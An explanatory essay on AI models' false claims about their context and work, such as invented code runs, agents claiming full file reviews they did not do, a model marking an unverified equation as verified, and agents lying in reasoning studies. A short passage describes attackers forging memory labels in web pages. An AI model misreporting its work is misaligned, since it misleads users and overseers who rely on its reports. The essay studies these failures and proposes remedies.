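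False approvals in a summary are dangerous because an agent may act on them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries in which an agent had recorded permission that the history did not support. In the main test, agents working from these summaries took unauthorised actions in 16 of 60 runs. The number fell to 4 when the researchers corrected the summaries to show the actual state of the permission, and to zero when agents had the full history. With the corrected summaries, agents also asked for confirmation in 37 runs, up from 2. In an earlier set of tests, however, agents with the full history still acted without permission in 7 of 36 runs.

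After its history is summarised, an agent often cannot tell what its tools reported from what the summariser inferred. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Successful agents probably follow their summaries too, so this does not show how often following a summary causes harm. The paper's remedy is to compare each entry with the original history and delete unsupported ones before the agent receives the summary.

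## Claims about thoughts and actions that left no record

Models also claim to have picked a number, run a program or read a page when the context contains no record of it. If Maren asks the assistant to think of a secret number for the choir's raffle, it will probably reply that it has one. The number isn't in the conversation, so she can't look it up, but researchers have found a way to test whether it exists.

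### The secret number test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then added a scripted reply in the assistant's turn, saying that it had thought of one, and asked whether it was a particular number, such as 7. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate trials, always after the same instruction and reply.

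Suppose a model picks a number *x* with probability *P(x)* before the question arrives, and then answers honestly. It says "yes" to number *i* only if *i* is the number it picked, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}(i = x) = \sum_x P(x) = 1$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if *i* equals *x* and 0 otherwise. The model may strongly favour 7 or pick differently in each trial, but the ten probabilities still have to add up to 1. If they don't, the model either had no fixed number or did not answer honestly. These are the sums for nine of the 17 models:

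| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.005 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05, so they denied nearly every number they could have picked. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models estimate how likely a guess is to be right. A guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so "no" is the safer answer.

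A sum near 1 does not prove that a model has a fixed number, because a model that picked a new number each time it was asked could also reach 1. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question and, apart from rounding, the stored keys and values were identical each time. If the keys and values had contained a choice, GPT-4o should have said "yes" to one number nearly every time. The sum also changed with the range, from 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. If GPT-4o had a fixed number, the sum would have stayed at 1.

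Huang and colleagues also had models play a form of twenty questions with up to 250 questions. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, and they attribute this mainly to the model having no fixed object. But it still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they told it the object at every step, which means much of the problem must come from comparing objects.

In Huang and colleagues' third experiment, a magic trick, the user asks the model to think of four numbers and rearrange them in a series of steps. The last number left always equals one that was set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 named matching numbers in all 150 trials, and o3-mini did so in 96.7%. The researchers had scripted the assistant's earlier replies, so neither model had chosen any numbers before the final question. A reasoning model can invent four numbers at that point, work through the steps and report the result as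 a memory. GPT-4.1 often refused to answer because the conversation contained no actual numbers. These refusals were accurate reports about its context, although Huang and colleagues treat them as errors.

### Reasoning discarded between turns

The scripted replies also gave reasoning models no turn to choose a number themselves. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) let models make the choice. A reasoning model can choose a secret word in its private reasoning, but chat software usually discards that reasoning before the next turn. The model's context then includes its statement that it has chosen a word, but not the word itself.

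The researchers had four models host Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other candidates. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as a medical student might ask it to for practice. The table shows how often the models passed in 50 runs of each kind.

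| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

In Hangman, keeping the reasoning fixed most of the problem. Qwen3 32B's low scores as the patient may have another cause, since it tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure.

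In Hangman, a private note of under 100 tokens that the software had the model rewrite each turn worked about as well, scoring 76% to 100%. Four existing memory systems scored 0% to 14%, because they store what was said in the conversation and the secret word was never said.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model that sees only the public conversation can't reliably keep such a secret. The reason, as with an unmarked cut, is that the model receives identical text whichever word it chose. The exception is a model that would always choose the same word, since it could work the word out again at each turn. Post-trained models often settle on the same topic every time, as the haggis experiments showed, so a consistent answer does not prove that the model remembered anything.

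The researchers found the same failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the software discards a model's reasoning between turns, the claim "I have a word in mind" is no longer true a turn later, so the same model could be right in one product and wrong in another.

### Programs that never ran

In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. According to a summary on the programmers' site SegmentFault, when asked how it had timed a program, the model said it had run the test outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, and copied in the numbers. The summary also describes a conversation in which the model invented steps it claimed to have taken to generate a random prime number, then made excuses for the errors.

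Transluce suggested discarded reasoning as one contributing cause. When a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, the reasoning behind that answer may be gone, so the model has to explain the answer without it. This could explain the MacBook claim. It can't explain a false claim to have run code made in the same reply as the original reasoning, because the model still had that reasoning. OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims on training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, according to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Both causes may contribute. Training may encourage the first claim, and the missing reasoning may lead the model to invent more when the user asks about it.

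Later models have improved on some tests of this kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that call for a tool the model does not have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out the tool call and its result as if a program had run. The invented result becomes part of the context, and the model could later cite it as evidence.

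OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a task needs a search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra. These ratios show an improvement but not how common the problem remains. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour.

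### Files that agents say they have read

A false claim to have read a file is easier to check, because the software logs every file an agent opens. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of documents or code and report how they had scoped the review. Every collection fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had received even one line from it that appeared nowhere else in the collection. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's final report with the list of touched files.

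Agents failed to touch every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The last three columns cover only these incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
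| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, so the false claims hid real failures. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the user that the review was incomplete.

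Some agents hand part of the work to other agents, called subagents, and may repeat a subagent's false claim. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents touched every file more often, but they still falsely claimed a full review in half of the incomplete runs.

These rates don't apply to every task. The researchers used only five review tasks, which they developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, the agents could have avoided the false claims by saying they had not read everything.

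### Confabulation, guessing, stock phrases and lying

A false claim to have read a file could be a confabulation, a guess, a stock phrase from training or a lie. The user sees the same sentence in each case, but researchers can look for different evidence of each.

| Explanation | How the claim changes with the context | Whether the model has the correct answer | Whether the falsehood serves a goal |
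|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The details fit the question but not what happened | No, or it does not use it | No |
| Guess | It follows what is likely, and may vary between attempts | No | No |
| Stock phrase | It hardly changes, whether or not it is true | Possibly, but the phrase does not depend on it | No |
| Lie | It changes when the reason to deceive disappears | Yes | Yes |

The answers about the secret number look like guesses, since "no" is usually right and the models gain nothing by hiding a number. If a model would say it had thought of a number whether or not it had picked one, the claim is a stock phrase. The MacBook story is probably a confabulation, because its details answer the user's question but describe a computer the model did not use.

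Researchers can recognise a stock phrase by comparing runs in which the claim would be true with runs in which it would be false. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material were about as likely to claim a full review as those that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that the claims depended little on how much the agents had read.

One proposed explanation for false claims of finished work is that training rewarded such claims without checking whether the work was done. If so, a model might repeat them later without aiming to deceive the user. OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by rewarding models for admitting that they could not do impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

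To show that a model lied, researchers need evidence that it had the correct answer. This evidence could come from the model's internal activity, as with the traces behind source reports, or from its written reasoning. Smyth and colleagues did not examine internal activity and make no claims about intent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not." This looks like a lie that made the work appear finished. However, the description comes from an automated monitor's summary, and OpenAI does not give the reasoning itself.

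Reasoning can also turn a knowing falsehood into something closer to a mistake. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for a person had to weigh honesty against confidentiality and finishing a task. Of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of the 20 then dismissed the doubt with further arguments, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Only 8 of the 41 claims were completely invented. In most cases, the agent started from something true and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted.

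An instruction never to lie for Alice did not reduce the rate of false claims, but the number of false claims that the reasoning did not acknowledge rose from 9 to 16. The lack of an admission in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a false claim was an honest mistake.

A model can also mislead by confidently stating an answer it is unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" of this. Such an answer could be correct, so a test that scored only accuracy would miss the problem.

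Testing whether false claims serve a goal is harder, because almost any answer might please the user. Researchers could give an agent the same credit for admitting that it had not read a file as for reading it. If the agent made false claims only when an admission earned less credit, that would suggest that the claims served a purpose. If it still made them when the credit was equal, habit or confabulation would be more likely.

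### Disagreement over the word "confabulation"

Critics of the word "confabulation" object that it implies a memory with a gap in it and a belief in whatever fills the gap. A patient who confabulates about last weekend lived through that weekend and believes the story. But a model that says it ran code on a laptop had no such experience, and nobody has shown that it believes anything about the laptop. It may just be writing what a human programmer would say in that conversation. The words "without awareness" in the definition may also suggest that the model could have been aware.

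Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because they find it more exact. In medicine, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there, but people who write about AI use the word for wrong facts, misread documents, invented actions and sometimes lies. "Confabulation" describes a narrower problem, in which a model gives a specific account of its own past or reasons without a record to base it on.

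The objection about belief is a good reason not to use the word as an explanation. The word is still useful as a description if it means only that an account does not depend on what happened and that there is no evidence of deceit. Many false claims to have read every file remain unclassified under that definition, because researchers have not ruled out deceit.

### A causal condition on introspective reports

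A model's account of its own thoughts may also be true, so researchers need a way to tell a real report from one that is accurate by luck. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Under this condition, the model does not have to be conscious or have direct access to its own mind.

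Comșa and Shanahan examine a short poem about elephants by Gemini 1.5 Pro and the model's account, given when asked, of its creative process. The model wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times" and made small changes, but it had no means of reading anything aloud. Other parts of the account are less clearly false, since "thinking about" elephants might loosely describe activity in the network that represents their features. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report as introspection, because imitation of human writers explains it better than any link to what happened inside the model.

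Their other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks the next token. The model does not receive the setting, but it can read its own text, which becomes more erratic at a high temperature. When they told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had a temperature and asked whether it was high or low, it correctly called a low setting "relatively low" because its replies had been consistent. At a high setting, it denied having a temperature.

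These two replies alone don't show that the model can detect the setting, since a model that always said "low" would also have got the first one right. To show a causal link, a researcher would have to change the temperature repeatedly and check that the reports changed with it. Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model introspects in a minimal sense when it correctly infers its temperature from its own text.

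Another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion, so on a stricter view the first model has only interpreted text that it happened to write. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of inference because some philosophers think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

On either view, a report of the secret number fails the condition if the model never chose a number, because there is no state to report. Researchers changed some source reports by editing the cache. Those reports meet the causal part of the condition, at least in those experiments, because they depended on stored traces of how the model had answered.

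A similar condition applies to claims about actions, such as reading a file, as to claims about internal states. If an agent says "I read every file" after every job, it will be right whenever it has read them all, but the statement won't help the user tell those jobs from the jobs where it skipped some.

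## What an honest assistant should say about its context

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both companies ask for honesty. Anthropic's document is a constitution for Claude, which the company also uses in training. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and its latest version has specific rules for claims about memory and context.

### What the companies ask of their models

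OpenAI updated the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers earlier chats, memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes its main rules. A model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It must not claim that something is saved, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this is true.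 When a user asks how it used their context, it should answer fully and correctly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy, apart from several new pages on context. In his summary, the model should use what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" when it can.

An assistant that uses a note without mentioning it makes no false claim, but it can hide a mistake. If the assistant had told Maren only that her choir could get up to €4,000, she would not have known that the answer depended on a note about the number of singers, and she could not have corrected the note. The Spec partly covers this case. KIberblick reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

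The Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also moved the rule "Control and communicate side effects" from the level that only OpenAI controls to one that users can override.

Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to "high standards of honesty". Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its apps, which are the standing instructions Claude receives before the user's first message. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to answer some questions by saying it doesn't know and referring people to the support site. That would also be a good answer to many questions about memory settings, which a model often can't see.

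These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

### Declining to reveal instructions and denying that they exist

A company may have good reasons to keep its instructions to a model private. Suppose the arts council puts an assistant on its website and tells it not to discuss next year's budget. If Maren asks whether it has any instructions about the budget, the assistant can decline to answer by saying "I can't share my instructions." Saying "I have no instructions about that" would be a false context report, as would saying "I have no information about the budget" if the figures are in its context.

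The Model Spec's rules allow a model to leave out some of what is in its context. In an example that KIberblick describes, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Leaving it out is not a denial, because the message makes no claim about what the model knows. But if someone asks how the model used its context, it should answer fully and correctly. An open refusal is incomplete but correct, while a denial is both incomplete and incorrect.

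Anthropic's honesty standard also seems to leave little room for Claude to deny having a system prompt, since refusing to share it can protect the same information without a false statement. In Anthropic's own apps, a denial would contradict the company's *System Prompts*, which publishes the prompts for those apps. The document explains that these prompts do not apply to the API, where other developers write their own instructions for Claude and may want to keep them private.

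Sometimes a refusal gives the secret away. If an office assistant refuses to discuss a colleague's plans only when there is something to hide, anyone can work out what the refusal means. To protect the secret, the assistant has to decline equally often in both cases:

$$P(\text{decline} \mid \text{secret}) = P(\text{decline} \mid \text{no secret})$$

A general rule such as "I don't pass on what other people tell me" achieves this without a lie, but the assistant must then refuse harmless questions too.

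### Claiming no more than the model can check

A simple standard for context reports is that a model should claim no more than it can check. It can check something by reading its context or by using a tool, such as a file search. In the notation used earlier for cuts, *C(h)* is the text that remains of a history *h*. A report *r* then meets the standard in a context *c* if

$$r \text{ is true of every plausible } h \text{ for which } C(h) = c$$

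When the software might have removed older messages without a trace, an honest assistant should say "These are all the messages I can see" rather than "This is our whole conversation."

The word "plausible" matters because a developer could in principle have written every message under the user's label, and a model that had to allow for that could never say "you wrote this". In an ordinary chat app, the model can reasonably rely on the label. The standard therefore depends on what information the model has about the software around it, which is a reason for companies to provide that information.

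The ability to check helps only if the model uses it. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file could have compared the list of files with their own tool calls. When a quick check is available, it is better than careful wording. If Maren's assistant can search the whole handbook for "deadline" and "closing date", it should do so before commenting on what the file contains.

A tool's report can also be wrong. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, a developer's account of working with Claude Code, Leth (2026) describes a website feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. It reported its attempts as submissions, even though the search service was rejecting all of them. Another feature reported that it had cleared stored copies of pages, but the names it had received matched no real page. An assistant that repeated either message would mislead the user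 without inventing anything. It could instead say, "The script reports 40 submissions. I haven't checked whether the service accepted them."

Even a report that the tests pass covers only what the tests check. In another of Leth's projects, a new safety check made one operation 22 times slower, and nearly all the tests missed it because they checked for correct results, not speed. These are one developer's experiences, so they do not show how common such errors are.

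After a successful tool call, a model can say that it has removed a saved note, but not that the information is gone. For example, Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that a memory summary built from a deleted ChatGPT conversation can remain for 30 more days.

### Maren's four answers, rewritten

Here is how the standard would change what the assistant told Maren:

| Original claim | Claim the assistant could check | When the original would be justified |
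|---|---|---|
| "You told me that last week." | "I have a saved note that your choir has fewer than forty singers. Is that right?" | The note records that Maren said it, and when |
| "The file does not mention a deadline." | "I find no deadline in the part of the file I can see." | The assistant has the complete file and has searched all of it |
| "I took that from your document." | "Your handbook gives the €4,000 limit on page 12." | A test has shown that the answer depended on the handbook |
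| "This is our whole conversation." | "These are all the messages I can see. Earlier ones may be missing." | The software confirms that nothing has dropped out |

The revised first answer ends with a question because the note may be out of date or may record the assistant's own guess. If the choir has grown to 45 singers, Maren can say so before she applies.

The assistant should be more exact about the deadline if it can. It could say, "I have pages 1 to 170 and find no deadline there," so that Maren knows where to look next.

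The third rewrite replaces a claim about how the model produced its answer with one about what the handbook states. Maren can check the new claim on page 12, and it probably tells her what she wanted to know. The cache experiments suggest that some models do have information about where an answer came from, so "I took that from your document" may be more than a guess. But the model can't verify that statement by rereading the document. If it can't find the figure in the handbook, it should tell her, "I can't find €4,000 in the handbook, so please check before you apply."

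The last rewrite would stop Maren from sending the treasurer an incomplete copy. If the app still shows the older messages, the assistant could also suggest copying them from there.

Users and companies can ask for claims that no model could check. In March 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a prompt that Anthropic offers to people switching to Claude from another assistant. Users paste it into the old assistant to get a list of every memory it has stored about them, and the assistant must then "confirm whether that is the complete set or if any remain". If the old product shows its model only the notes that seem relevant, the model cannot know whether there are others. It could answer, "These are all the notes I can see. Your settings page may show more."

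### When careful wording is tiresome or false

An assistant that attached a warning to every sentence would be exhausting to use, and the warnings could be untrue. If the assistant has the entire handbook, saying "in the part of the file I can see" wrongly suggests that there is another part, and Maren may waste an hour looking for it.

A warning that never varies is also useless. If a model adds "I may not have the whole file" to every answer, the user can't tell when part of the file is missing. A general instruction to be cautious can push a model toward such constant warnings, as it did with Qwen in the tests by Min and colleagues.

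The standard requires only that the claim match the evidence, so a model with the complete file should answer plainly, without such warnings. Accurate wording can also be brief. "I don't see one" is shorter than "The file does not mention a deadline." A longer explanation is worthwhile when it would change what the user does, such as when they are about to miss a grant deadline.

Another objection is that "I remember" is an acceptable everyday phrase. A hotel receptionist might say "I remember you like a quiet room" after glancing at a guest's record, and few guests would feel deceived. Most users of an assistant with a memory feature might likewise take "I remember" to mean the product has stored something. If so, the phrase is true whenever the stored note supports what follows.

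This seems right for small talk, but less so when the user asks how the assistant knows something, or disagrees. If Maren says, "I never told you that," and the assistant replies, "I remember you saying it," it claims a memory of the conversation that contradicts hers. But the assistant may have only a one-line note that doesn't say who wrote it. In that case, it should say that it is reading a note, quote the line and offer to correct it.

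### How users react when a chatbot forgets

Some users might prefer an assistant that keeps up the impression of a continuous relationship. The most detailed evidence comes from a student thesis at Leiden University, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Danisan interviewed eight users of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

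Eleven of the twelve people said the chatbot had forgotten something at least once, and ten said they felt annoyed or frustrated. Six described stronger feelings when the forgotten information was personal. One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another spoke of "losing trust" after it happened repeatedly.

Danisan looked for people who had experienced a chatbot forgetting, so the interviews can't show how common it is. They also don't compare a chatbot that discloses its memory limits with one that doesn't. Participants were reacting to lost information, which better wording would not have restored. Still, if people are hurt because they expected to be remembered, an assistant that exaggerates its memory could make the disappointment worse.

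One participant who had to remind ChatGPT how to talk to them recalled a reply like "Oh yes, ha ha, silly me. I forgot," and sounded annoyed when describing it. The apology is another claim the model makes about its context that it may be unable to check, though it sounds candid. It implies that the model once had the instruction and lost it, when the software may never have passed it on. "I don't have that from our earlier chats, but I'll do it now" would be more accurate and perhaps less irritating.

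*The locked chat* (EshAlora, October 2026), a user's account, includes a clearer admission. It describes an interactive thriller of more than six thousand messages, played in a single chat with Claude models. After one compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 was missing several recent events and guessed one of them wrongly. When the user asked what it could see, it replied that it had no access to the earlier text, only to "a brief summary the system made" and its own notes. That answer meets the standard, but Claude gave it only after the wrong guess and a direct question, and the app had given no warning.

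Showing people everything can cause problems too. Mikhail Parakhin, quoted by Willison, says the team working on an early memory feature for Microsoft's Bing planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". People seem to have objected to what the profiles contained, and hiding such an entry does not stop it from affecting later answers.

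### What would help a model make accurate reports

Careful wording cannot supply information that a model lacks. Several changes to software and training could give the model more information about its context, or make it easier for the model to report that something is missing.

| Remedy | What it gives the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible gaps | A sign that text is missing at a certain place | Tested: markers helped models identify deleted lines |
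| Completeness notes | A way to tell whether it has everything | Tested: a count of the original items helped Claude Opus 4.8 but hardly helped Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source labels on memories | Who said something, and when | Proposed: Cahyono recommends storing the source of each note |
| Visible retrieval calls | A record of what it searched for and what it found | In use, but without a test of whether reports improve |
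| An option to abstain | A permitted way to answer "I can't tell" | Tested: it ended wrong totals from three models that had been filling in a compulsory field |
| Training on logged contexts | Practice in using the evidence it has | Proposed |

For Maren's question about the deadline, a completeness note such as "pages 1–170 of 300" would help most. It takes a few tokens and shows that the assistant can't answer for the whole file. An option to abstain also takes few tokens, but it adds no information. It helps a model that can already detect that something is missing but has no permitted way to report it.

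A source label would help an assistant judge when it can say "you told me that last week". The stored note could read "fewer than forty singers; said by Maren, 14 October" or "fewer than forty singers; guessed by the assistant". ChatGPT had something like this in 2025. According to an analysis Willison cites, its record of recent chats included the time of each chat and the user's messages, but not the assistant's replies. A model reading that record would not mistake its own earlier guess for something the user had said, unless the user had repeated it. But it could not check what it had told the user, and a web page the user had pasted in would still appear among the user's words.

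Attackers can also forge labels. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison also quotes, warn that if software uses special text to separate trusted from untrusted material, attackers can include the same text. A web page could contain a line that looks exactly like a memory label with Maren's name on it, and the assistant may then attribute the attacker's words to Maren more confidently than it would without a label. The software therefore has to write the label itself and stop documents from imitating it.

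When users can see a model's retrieval calls, the model can make claims about its searches that they can check. In September 2025, Willison found that Claude's memory worked through two search tools whose calls were visible to users, while ChatGPT automatically inserted details from earlier chats. After a search, a model can report, "I searched our past chats for 'deadline' and found nothing," and the user can confirm this and suggest a better search term. With automatic insertion, the model can infer much less from the absence of a note. Visible search loses this advantage if a product combines the two methods, as Claude now does, because the search then shows only part of what the model received.

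Developers could train models on logged contexts by saving the exact text a model received, asking the model questions about that text and rewarding answers that match the log. They would need pairs of contexts that call for different answers, such as a complete handbook and the first 170 pages of one, each with a note of its length. Rewarding the model only when it gets both right would keep it from earning rewards by always sounding certain or always adding a warning.

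Such training might not carry over to other kinds of claim, just as OpenAI's rewards for admitting that a task was impossible did not eliminate false claims about reading files. It also can't help a model detect that text was cut from its context if the cut leaves no trace, so the software has to add a notice.
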